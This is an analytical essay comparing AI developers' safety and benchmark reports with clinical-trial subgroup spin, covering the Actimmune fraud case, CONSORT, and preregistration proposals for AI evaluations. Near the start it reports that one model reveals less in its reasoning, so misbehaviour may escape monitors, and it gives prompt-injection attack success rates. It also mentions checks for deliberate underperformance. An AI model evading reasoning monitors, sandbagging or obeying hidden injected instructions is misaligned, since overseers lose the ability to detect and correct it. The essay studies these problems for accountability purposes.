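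OpenAI had better evidence from a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, and its other tests had found that Astra reveals less in that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags may be due to misbehaviour that went unnoticed.

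Gray Swan, an outside testing company, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material such as web pages or files. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These rates are higher than the success rates per attempt would be, but they are closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

### When a low score is good news

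Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. A high score can oblige the developer to adopt stronger safeguards. When OpenAI decided that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety policy, it tightened access to the model, extended its monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. A developer that wanted to avoid such measures would be tempted to stress the tasks its model had failed, which would be the counterpart of salvaging a disappointing trial.

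Stressing a failure can be reasonable. Suppose making a weapon takes five steps, all of them necessary. A model that helps with four of them scores 80% on average, but a beginner who relies on it still can't make the weapon. Active Site followed similar reasoning when it made completing all three core laboratory tasks the primary outcome of its trial.

The failed step is reassuring only if people can't get past it another way, such as by hiring an expert, and if the developer named it as essential before the test. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tasks will fail at least one 65% of the time. If the developer can decide afterwards that the failed task was the essential one, even a model this capable will usually look safe.

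The incentive to score low is weaker in cybersecurity, where customers pay for the ability to find flaws. OpenAI announced in the opening lines of its card that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. A high score for knowledge of biological weapons has no such commercial appeal.

### How the 2025 reports supported their safety conclusions

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and a group of three settled disagreements. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

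Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included describing in full how testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities and stating what result would have proved the safety conclusion wrong. Without such a statement, a developer can interpret almost any mixture of passes and failures as evidence that the model is safe. Reports met fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

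The developers published these reports before the standard existed, so the gaps do not mean they broke a rule. The three reports were also among the most detailed of their time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

One example in the STREAM comparison shows how the details of a test can make a model look less dangerous. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests problem-solving in laboratory work. OpenAI had used a version in which the model chooses one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must choose all the correct ones. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier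 version had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement.

There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier version for this reason. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI had itself changed another biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions and clearly explained the change.

In the second example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models on six chemical and biological tests. When the researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took the harder version, but it makes Gemini's results look considerably more worrying than they did in Google's chart.

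Other critics argued in 2025 that the companies' reports mostly failed to support their safety conclusions. OpenAI had described its models as close to its high-risk level in biology, and o3 had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests that included an expert comparison. OpenAI did not explain why these results left the model below that level. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely get people through the critical stages of making a weapon, but did not say how its multiple-choice results supported this. That conclusion could be true even if the model often helped a great deal.

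The critics also thought that developers underestimated their models' abilities by testing them badly. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 after the company allowed for several attempts. Repetition alone can have an effect this large, since a model that succeeds in 15% of independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The critics admitted that they had picked striking examples, so these cases don't show how common the problem was.

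According to the STREAM comparison, several developers share further details privately with government AI institutes, so they can argue that their public reports are not the only check on them. This is a better defence for withholding test material than for withholding reasoning, because a company could state what score would change its conclusion without revealing any test questions.

### What has changed since 2025

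The largest companies now publish much longer reports for at least some of their models. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing any safety documentation, and that an AI governance expert called the six-page card that followed "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller report later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It has sections on how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, independent testing, and whether the model might have underperformed deliberately.

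Google DeepMind also gave a reassuring overall result and a less reassuring partial one equal prominence in that report. In the headings of its first two findings on AI research, it reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and then that some components of the work are becoming automated, though humans remain involved. A developer that wanted to emphasise what its model failed to do could have reported the second finding only in a table.

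The companies have also become more willing to admit danger or doubt. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level, and Anthropic wrote that it held its judgement of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* separates tests for catastrophic risks from ordinary content safety, so a good result on everyday requests cannot raise the model's apparent score on weapons.

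Smaller updates get much less public scrutiny. Google DeepMind published no scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash from tests for dangerous abilities. It wrote that the model was unlikely to reach any of the company's warning levels because it had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had not reached any.

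## Which trial rules restrain subgroup claims, and have they worked?

Trial rules have made misleading subgroup claims easier to detect, but there is little evidence that the rules have made such claims rarer. Most of the rules govern what researchers disclose rather than what they put in a headline. A misleading headline can be prosecuted as fraud, but in the case of the lung drug Actimmune, prosecutors had to prove that a chief executive meant to deceive.

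### What each rule requires

| Rule | What it requires | Who enforces it | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration | A dated public entry naming the primary outcome | Medical journals and, for many trials, the law | Switching to a more favourable outcome |
| Statistical analysis plan | A list of analyses, fixed before anyone compares the treatments | Sponsors and drug regulators | Choosing analyses to suit the data |
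| CONSORT 2025 | A report that separates prespecified from post hoc analyses | Journal editors and reviewers | Passing off a late finding as a planned one |
| Journal policies | An interaction test for each subgroup claim | Journal editors | Mistaking significance in one group for a difference between groups |
| ICEMAN | Answers to five questions about a subgroup claim | Nobody, since its use is voluntary | Believing weak claims |
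| European Medicines Agency guideline | Advance reasons for expecting subgroups to differ | The agency, when it assesses a drug | Licensing a drug on a chance finding |

Registering a trial sets in advance what would count as failure. Medical journal editors want researchers to register before the first patient enrols, while the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), allows up to 21 days afterwards, according to *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019). But researchers are asked to register outcomes, not subgroups, so if the registered outcome is null, they can still search for a favourable subgroup without contradicting the entry.

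In a statistical analysis plan, researchers write down how they will analyse the data, including any subgroups, before they learn which patients received which treatment. The plan restrains them only if outsiders can read it, and for years many plans stayed private.

The 2025 revision of CONSORT, the checklist for trial reports, is meant to change this. Authors should now state where readers can find the analysis plan as well as the protocol (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*). They should also list important changes made after the trial began, including any analyses that were not prespecified, and give the reasons. Under another new item, they should say where outsiders can get the patient data and statistical code, which outsiders could use to run the missing subgroup analyses themselves.

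*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* is stricter about subgroups than the CONSORT checklist. The checklist items are to report any subgroup analyses and to distinguish prespecified from post hoc ones. The longer guidance adds that authors should report which subgroups they examined, why, and how many they had planned. It also recommends interaction tests and reporting the estimated difference between subgroups with a confidence interval, not just a P value. An author could therefore complete the checklist without running an interaction test. The checklist also doesn't specify what authors should present first, only that their interpretation should be consistent with the results.

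In 2007, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published guidelines that call for interaction tests. Under these guidelines, authors should include a subgroup result in the abstract only if the analysis was prespecified and concerned the primary outcome, and they should interpret it in light of all the planned subgroup analyses. This is the only one of the six rules that directly limits a subgroup's prominence, and it doesn't apply to press releases.

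ICEMAN (Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses), which Schandelmaier and colleagues published in 2020, is for readers and reviewers. It poses five questions about a subgroup claim from a trial:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict which group would benefit more?
2. Does earlier evidence support the difference?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
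4. Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or correct for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is a measurement such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off?

ICEMAN users then rate the claim's credibility from very low to high. An interaction P value between 0.01 and 0.05 counts somewhat against a claim, and only a value of 0.005 or less counts strongly in its favour. Of the stroke subgroups that later failed in new trials, four had reported interaction tests. All four P values were between 0.01 and 0.05, so ICEMAN would have marked these subgroups down on this question.

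The European Medicines Agency advises on whether Europe should license a drug, so it can recommend against a licence as well as criticise a claim. In its 2019 guideline, the agency asks companies to consider before a trial which patients might plausibly respond differently. After a null result, it normally expects a new trial before it accepts that a drug works in a subgroup.

Regulators can also state their doubts about a subgroup result on a drug's label. Tanniou and colleagues describe MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol in 3,991 patients with heart failure, which stopped early because the drug reduced deaths. In a post hoc analysis, the FDA found that the death rate was 45% lower on the drug outside the United States but 5% higher among American patients (interaction P = 0.003). The American label states that the drug seemed to have less effect on deaths in American patients, and that nobody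 knows whether the difference is real or due to chance.

### The Actimmune press release

In August 2002, the American drug company InterMune announced that its drug Actimmune helped patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, live longer. The trial behind the announcement had failed. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Raman and Rao, 2013) describes the trial's history. Government lawyers wrote the brief to defend a fraud conviction, so its account is one-sided, but it draws on testimony from people who had run the trial.

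InterMune's chief executive, W. Scott Harkonen, had a strong commercial motive. Actimmune was the company's main source of revenue, but the FDA had approved it only for two rare childhood diseases. A lung patient would pay about $50,000 a year for it, and Harkonen had told sales staff that the market was worth $2.5 billion.

The trial's primary outcome was survival without worsening of the lungs, and the result was far from significant (P = 0.52). The protocol also ranked ten secondary outcomes, and Actimmune had no significant effect on any of them. Overall survival ranked seventh, partly because the planners expected too few deaths for a reliable analysis. Mortality was 40% lower on the drug, but chance could explain the difference (P = 0.084).

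InterMune's chief statistician, Michael Crager, then examined patients with relatively good lung function. After seeing that result, Harkonen ordered two more analyses. One divided patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, and the other combined the mild and moderate ones.

| Patients | Deaths on Actimmune | Deaths on placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively good lung function | 3 of 90 | 12 of 92 | 0.024 |
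| Mild and moderate cases combined | 6 of 126 (4.8%) | 21 of 128 (16.4%) | 0.004 |

(The government's brief describes the 92 as patients with worse lung function, but they were presumably the placebo patients in the same subgroup.)

The last result's P value of 0.004 survives a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, but the protocol listed 19 outcomes, and the subgroups added further comparisons. The three grades of severity had no generally accepted definitions, so InterMune chose its own. Patients with severe disease died more often on Actimmune than on placebo, which is hard to explain if the drug prolongs life.

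According to trial testimony, Harkonen indicated that Crager would "cut that data and slice it" until the company had the results it wanted. He also told Crager not to send the FDA every analysis, because the company did not want to look as if it was searching for a better one. The head of the trial's independent monitoring committee, InterMune's own chief medical officer and an FDA official warned Harkonen that the survival finding was unreliable or impossible to interpret.

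The press release was headlined "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF", with the subheading "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". In the text, InterMune acknowledged that the primary outcome was not significant, but did not mention that all ten secondary outcomes had also failed or that it had found the 70% figure only by reanalysing the data afterwards. Harkonen had not let anyone with clinical or statistical training review a complete draft.

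In 2009, a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud (fraud committed by electronic communication) and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation with six months of home confinement, a $20,000 fine and, as Scrip reported, 200 hours of community service. Both sides appealed, according to *First Amendment Argument Fails in Appeal of Wire Fraud Conviction* (Walsh, 2013).

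Harkonen argued that the press release was a scientific opinion protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and that juries should not settle scientific disagreements. Many researchers would share his worry about juries, since people can honestly disagree about what a P value of 0.084 for survival shows.

In *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), the Ninth Circuit upheld both the conviction and the sentence. The judges agreed that "genuine debates of any sort are, by definition, not fraudulent", but the jury had found that this was not such a debate, and the Constitution does not protect fraudulent speech. Harkonen had called no medical or statistical expert at trial to dispute the government's witnesses. He submitted his best expert evidence only at sentencing, and the judges would not overturn a verdict because of evidence the jury had never considered.

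The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the conviction stood until January 2021, when President Trump granted Harkonen a full pardon. The White House (2021) described the offence as fraud "based on a misleading caption in a press release". This description leaves out the repeated analyses and the omissions from the text, which the prosecution had also relied on.

InterMune had meanwhile tested the subgroup claim properly in a follow-up trial, INSPIRE, which enrolled 826 patients with mild to moderate disease and stopped early because the drug was not helping. King and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2009 that 15% of patients on Actimmune had died, compared with 13% on placebo.

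Even this successful prosecution shows that fraud law can reach little of the practice. The trial judge accepted that a company may put a "positive spin" on its results if it does so with "candor and disclosure". In another 2013 case, which Verrilli and colleagues discuss, a federal appeals court held that authors who accurately describe their data and methods do not commit false advertising by drawing a disputed scientific conclusion. If InterMune had disclosed its three rounds of analysis in the press release, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against the same headline.

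The prosecutors also needed unusually good evidence of intent, including testimony from the statistician who had run the analyses. Seven years passed between the press release and the verdict. Even if a prosecution that slow punishes a false claim, it can't stop doctors from acting on the claim before the verdict.

### Do more trials now use interaction tests?

The best evidence on statistical practice comes from *No improvement in the reporting of clinical trial subgroup effects* (Gabler, Duan and colleagues, 2016). The researchers randomly sampled 437 trials from five leading medical journals. Two people read each report and recorded whether it gave any subgroup result and, if so, whether the authors had tested for a difference between subgroups.

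| Year of publication | Trials | Reported a subgroup result | Of those, used an interaction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 119 | 74 (62%) | 57 (77%) |
| 2010 | 144 | 79 (55%) | 54 (68%) |
| 2013 to early 2014 | 174 | 117 (67%) | 74 (63%) |

By these figures, the share of all trials that reported a subgroup without an interaction test rose from 14% to 25%, even though the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published its policy in 2007 and CONSORT had revised its checklist in 2010. In that journal, 65% of the trials that reported subgroups used an interaction test. The other four journals ranged from 57% to 86%, a spread that chance could explain.

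The decline was only just significant (P = 0.046), so it may not be real. An earlier study that used the same definitions found rates of 43% in 1994 and 48% in 1999. Practice therefore improved a good deal over two decades, but the improvement seems to have stopped around 2007. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the earlier improvement came from guidelines and how much from better statistical training.

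Among trials that reported subgroups, 80% of those with a null primary outcome used an interaction test, compared with 63% of those with a significant one. Perhaps editors and reviewers examine subgroups more closely when the main result is null. Industry-funded trials used interaction tests less often than others (61% against 77%), which is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found in their sample from 2007.

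However, an interaction test is only a partial measure of good conduct. Gabler and colleagues did not record whether authors stressed a favourable subgroup in the abstract. A trial could pass their check while clearly using a subgroup to salvage a disappointing result, or fail it because of one harmless line in a table.

The evidence on CONSORT is more encouraging, but it concerns how completely trials are reported. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which found that journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items. They acknowledge that this does not prove CONSORT was the cause, since journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors.

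### Does registration reduce spin?

Registration hasn't even kept researchers to their primary outcomes. Won and colleagues examined 322 acupuncture trials published between 2013 and 2017. Of the 64 that had registered on time and named a primary outcome in the final report, 25 (39%) had changed it. In 15 of those 25, the change favoured a significant result. Registration did at least help to expose these changes, which readers could discover only because the registry had kept the original version.

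They then looked for spin in the abstracts of the 78 trials with null primary outcomes:

| Registration | Null trials | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 27 | 13 (48%) |
| Late | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| None | 26 | 17 (65%) |

With the first two rows combined, 52% of registered trials contained spin, compared with 65% of unregistered ones. The difference was not significant (P = 0.335), but the study was much too small to show that registration makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 percentage points less spin in registered trials to 9 points more. Reliably detecting a true difference of 13 percentage points would take about 200 null trials in each group.

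The comparison also leaves out the trials where registration might matter most. Won and colleagues could identify a null trial only if its published report named the primary outcome. Only 32% of unregistered trials did so, against 81% of registered ones, so the unregistered trials that remained were probably more careful than most. If the researchers in an unregistered trial had replaced a null primary outcome with a significant one without disclosing it, their trial would have counted as a success and been left out.

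Other differences could bias the result in the opposite direction. Registered trials were larger and more often concealed the allocation order from staff enrolling patients. Researchers who take such care may write more cautious abstracts whether or not they register.

Registration may change the form that spin takes. Researchers claimed that the treatment worked, without taking the null result into account, in 4 of the 27 null trials registered on time and 11 of the 26 unregistered trials. They acknowledged the null result but stressed something more favourable in another 6 of the 27 registered trials and none of the unregistered ones. Researchers may be more willing to admit a failure that anyone can look up. But this contrast was itself chosen post hoc from several types of spin, so it is only a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

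The acupuncture trials offer almost no evidence about subgroup claims specifically. The checklist had a category for non-significant subgroup results presented as beneficial, but no trial fell into it.

Newer surveys provide only indirect evidence. The 2025 allergy survey and the 2026 myeloma survey found spin about as often as Boutron and colleagues had in reports from 2006, soon after leading journals began to require registration. The surveys cover different specialties and use different checklists, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that spin hasn't fallen much.

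### When may researchers keep looking after a null result?

Readers can also be too strict about a failed primary outcome. The statistician Stuart Pocock and the cardiologist Gregg Stone argued in 2016 that sorting trials into positive and negative at P = 0.05 is too simple. They proposed 12 questions to ask after a null result, including whether the trial was too small, whether it used the right dose and whether other trials point the same way.

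A small trial of the heart failure drug bisoprolol shows why trial size matters. Among 621 patients, deaths were 20% lower on the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 15% higher. Researchers followed up this inconclusive overall result with a trial of 2,647 patients. Deaths in that trial were 34% lower on the drug, a difference that chance could hardly explain, so the researchers did not need to find a favourable subgroup.

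Pocock and Stone were far more sceptical. They regarded a favourable subgroup in a null trial as at best a hypothesis for a new trial, even if the interaction test was significant, unless there was a strong biological reason to believe it. They struggled to think of any such benefit that a later trial had confirmed.

A harder case is TOPCAT, a trial of spironolactone for heart failure in six countries. The drug reduced bad outcomes by 11% overall, which was not statistically significant. Patients in Russia and Georgia had unusually few bad outcomes, which suggested that doctors there had enrolled the wrong patients or run the trial badly. Without those two countries, the reduction was 18% (P = 0.026). This analysis is more credible than InterMune's because the reason for excluding the two countries did not depend on how well the drug had worked there. But the exclusion was post hoc, and doctors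 disagree about whether the result justifies using the drug.

Pocock and Stone argue that only remarkable circumstances justify calling a trial a success after its primary outcome has failed. Their main example is CAPRICORN, which tested carvedilol after heart attacks. The drug had no significant effect on the primary outcome, a combination of deaths and hospital admissions (P = 0.30), but deaths alone were 23% lower (P = 0.03). After much debate, the FDA approved the drug for these patients. Other trials had already shown that similar drugs worked, and deaths alone had been CAPRICORN's primary outcome until the investigators changed it partway through.

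## Which of these rules could work for AI model reports?

AI developers could follow most of the trial rules with little effort. The most useful step would be to name a new model's headline tests in advance, although a developer could get round this by training the model for those tests. Existing standards for AI reports are mostly about fuller disclosure, and the law places few limits on which true result a developer puts first.

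The table gives an AI version of each rule, what it would settle in the four-part test for salvaging, and the easiest way to evade it.

| Rule for the developer | What it would settle | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Name the headline tests before final testing | What the overall result is, whether it disappointed, and whether the developer chose a slice late | Train the model for the named tests |
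| Keep the same tests across releases and explain removals | What the overall result is, and whether it disappointed | Keep easy tests on which no new model does badly |
| Show all slices beside the overall score | Whether a slice is more prominent than the overall result | Merge weak slices with strong ones |
| Give the number of questions and exclusions | Whether the overall result really disappointed | Drop awkward questions before the count begins |
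| Test whether a slice differs from the rest | None of the four parts, only whether the slice is likely to be real | Understate how many slices there were |
| Repeat a highlighted slice on fresh questions | None of the four parts, only how large the gain is | Repeat until the result is good |
| Label findings made after testing | Whether the developer chose the slice late | Call a late finding planned |

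### Naming the headline tests in advance

Before final testing, a developer would publish a short, dated statement of how it will judge the new model. For the invented exam benchmark, the developer could state that it will compare the new model's overall score on all 2,000 questions with its current model's, and that it will count a gain of less than two points as no clear improvement. If the developer then led its launch post with the law results, anyone could see that it had changed its mind.

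Naming tests in advance is harder to time for an AI model than for a trial. When researchers register a trial, its results don't exist yet. A developer can test a model at any time, even before the model is finished, so it may know roughly how the model will score before it names any test.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses the same problem in research that uses language models to classify data. A researcher can reword the instructions until the model gives the desired answer, then register that wording as the plan. The paper proposes that researchers register a plan and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they can't have tried out.

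Thomas and colleagues tested this with 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models, using tasks where they knew the right answer. In one task, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, so a researcher who wanted to show that people were eating less would need the model to pick the second day more often than that. They counted a result of 53% or more as a false finding. Of the 44 false findings, 32 (73%) did not recur when the same instructions and settings were used on the next model. In a second task, on detecting AI-written text, 17 of 23 false findings (74%) did not recur.

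Only about a quarter of all the food-diary results reached 53%, so the 73% means a set-up that had produced a false finding was about as likely to fail on the next model as any other set-up. Most of the false findings in this task were therefore probably due to luck, which a fresh test removes whether it uses the same model or a new one.

A developer could apply the idea by naming the headline tests for its next model when it launches the current one. This would also answer the objection that release schedules are too short. Researchers using the method of Thomas and colleagues would have waited about two weeks on average for a new model, but a developer could write its plan while its next model was still in training.

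Unlike those researchers, a developer builds the next model itself. With months of notice, it could train the model for the named tests, which would make the scores a weaker measure of the model's general ability. One partial solution is to announce the subject and scoring method publicly but have an outside organisation write the questions and keep them secret. *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, also suggests deciding at the start which tests will track progress during development and which will judge the finished model.

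Developers may also not want competitors to learn what their next model is for. A developer could publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the plan's text, and release the plan at launch. Even a small edit would produce a different string, so outsiders could check that the plan had not changed. The developer could still cheat by publishing hashes of ten plans and revealing only the one that suited its results, so a public registry would need to show how many plans each developer had filed. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a system of this kind, puts current adoption close to zero.

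A dishonest developer could run the tests first and register the plan afterwards. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a form that asks researchers how many versions of their instructions they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped their predictions. Researchers can lie on the form, but others may later contradict their written answers. Carro and colleagues add that outside reviewers can ask for changes to a plan, which causes problems for anyone who has already run the tests.

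Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments have a greater need for preregistration, because researchers can try so many versions. This was in response to some economists who argue that preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In a simulation with 2,430 versions of one experiment, Vaccaro measured whether an irrelevant number in a question pulled a model's estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the effect was strong, absent or reversed. Publishing the code for one version would let others reproduce its result, but they would not learn about the other 2,429.

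### Naming worrying safety results in advance

For a system card, the equivalent rule is to state in advance which results would make the developer treat a model as more dangerous. STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has this as one of its 28 criteria. To meet it in full, a developer must state what evidence would have overturned its safety conclusion, and whether it had registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside body. Another criterion covers whether the developer set its score thresholds before or after running each test.

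McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer sends five conditions to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States before testing a model. The developer will raise the model's risk rating if at least three are met. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that beginners using it improve by at least 30 percentage points.

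*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares three 2025 reports with STREAM, proposes a looser version. Developers would publish an "indicative" set of worrying results in advance but remain free to reach a different conclusion. OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests without fully explaining how it would combine them.

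A binding threshold would be easier to enforce, but the looser proposal makes more sense while nobody knows exactly which scores signal danger. A developer that published an indicative set and then dismissed a worrying result would at least have to explain why.

Secrecy is a weaker objection here than it seems. STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of a public report if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and the report includes a statement from that body. PREP-Eval also allows a plan to be kept private or shared only with trusted reviewers.

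### What preregistered AI evaluations have shown so far

Researchers preregistered several AI studies in 2025 and 2026, including Zhu's study of benchmark scores, Anthropic's study of programmers and Active Site's laboratory trial. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered part of their work, on 25 March 2026. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding on the last model before that date, and six did not on the first eligible model released afterwards.

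A preregistered plan can still change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how models' rankings depend on evaluation choices, logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result, and halted and reworked four defective runs. Readers can judge whether an audit with that many amendments is excellent or terrible only because they have the log.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), an evaluation of a system that writes personalised content, used rules that would suit developers. The researchers limited how many times they could modify the system and kept all the failed attempts. They could not use the formal test data to improve a later version and then present the same data as independent confirmation.

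There is little evidence on how much time and effort preregistration takes. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute says it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, cites research in which preregistration caused more stress and longer projects, although the researchers involved still recommended it. PREP-Eval has not yet had a real trial. Carro and colleagues illustrated it with five studies that others had already finished and one hypothetical case.

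None of these projects was a product launch. Evaluation Cards, the public system in which Reuel and colleagues collect benchmark results, has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Developers may still write such plans privately, and the system would miss those because it collects published material.

### Keeping the same tests across releases

A developer would choose a core set of tests, perhaps five, and report the results at every launch, weighting the tests the same way each time. If it dropped a test, it would explain why and publish the new model's score on it one last time. Without that score, readers couldn't tell whether the developer dropped the test because it was no longer useful or because the new model did badly on it.

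If developers reported the same overall measure at every launch, readers could also check whether a developer led with a subgroup result only when the overall result showed little or no improvement.

The main objection is that benchmarks quickly stop being useful. A developer could publish a retirement rule in advance, such as dropping a test once several companies' models score above 95%. It could also report the old and new models' scores on both the old test and its replacement at one launch. Statistical agencies use a similar overlap when they change the goods in a price index.

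Rerunning old tests costs little when a computer marks the answers, but much more when experts do. A small developer could reasonably keep a shorter list of tests.

A fixed list also lets developers keep training to the same tests. If scores on the core tests rise steadily while scores on unfamiliar questions stay flat, training to the test is a likely cause. The core set should therefore include at least one test with new questions for each release.

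### Showing every slice and every missing question

A developer that reports one slice of a benchmark should report all of them, using the categories that the benchmark's makers defined, in a table with the overall score in the top row. The table should also show the number of questions in each slice, how many the developer excluded, and how it scored refusals. For a benchmark with 57 subjects, most of this can go in an appendix.

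Developers could publish a complete table and still put only a favourable slice in the headline, so they would need another rule. Whenever a headline or opening paragraph mentions a slice, the next sentence should give the overall result.

This rule would leave developers free to choose their headline and require only one sentence, such as "Overall performance is unchanged." That is a small demand even if, as developers may object, a launch post is an advertisement and need not read like a scientific paper.

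STREAM already covers much of the information about questions and scoring. Its criteria include how many questions the model answered, how many the full test contains and how the developer chose any subset. They also include a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions, such as with different tools. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

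However, STREAM has no criterion for which tests a report must include or which result should come first. A developer could leave out its three most worrying tests and still get full marks for each of the other five by describing them perfectly. STREAM also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks so far, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangerous abilities.

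Evaluation Cards can help with omissions because outsiders maintain the system. It traces each score to a benchmark, slice and scoring method. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH", which refers to the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A reader who knew only the name "MATH" could easily compare that score with another model's result on different questions.

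The system also lists the information missing from each record, with a technical view for researchers and a plain-language summary for everyone else. Anyone can report a mistake through the website, where the EvalEval Coalition keeps a history of corrections.

Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or set minimum standards, so the only penalty for a developer is that its omissions are visible. The median benchmark's record contains only 10.7% of the information the system looks for. Above all, Evaluation Cards can display only published scores, so a model's chemistry score will be missing if the developer never releases it and nobody else runs the test.

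### Testing, repeating and labelling a favourable slice

A developer that highlights a new model's gain on law questions should test whether that gain differs from the gain on all the other questions combined. This is the interaction test from clinical trials, with a correction for the number of slices. It takes a few lines of code. NIST, the US standards agency, has published statistical methods for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrated them on 22 models and three benchmarks.

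Passing the test would not make the headline fair, because a real gain in law can still be unrepresentative. The developer could even cite the test to support a misleading launch post.

A developer could estimate the gain on a slice better by testing both models on new questions from the same subject. It would report the new result separately instead of averaging it with the one that prompted the retest. If both models score around 70%, and the standard error of the difference is about the same as for a single score, the developer would need about 460 questions for an 80% chance of confirming a true six-point gain, or about 115 for a true gain of 12 points.

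A developer that writes its own questions could make them easy for its model, or keep writing new sets until one gave a good result. An outside tester would be more credible. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in August 2026 to test models on datasets that developers can't see. The programme begins with image analysis, so it can't yet check a claim about law or coding.

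The easiest rule to adopt is to label late findings. A developer would write "We noticed this after testing" beside the law score. Without an earlier plan, readers would have to trust the label, so the rule works best if developers also name their tests in advance. Labelling need not discourage discovery. Vaccaro points out that a surprising result gains credibility if researchers call it exploratory and then confirm it in a preregistered study.

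### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, both from 2025, set requirements for reports on the most advanced models. Both deal with severe risks, so neither controls how a launch post presents an exam score.

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Carro and colleagues note that signatories must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks. They must send the EU's AI Office a model report with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which prevents them from submitting only flattering examples. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. This is close to STREAM's request for evidence that would overturn a safety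 conclusion. However, the public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing.

SB 53's main reporting duties apply to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A system card that stressed one failed step and concealed more worrying results might break this rule. But SB 53 does not require developers to name their tests in advance or report results for every slice.

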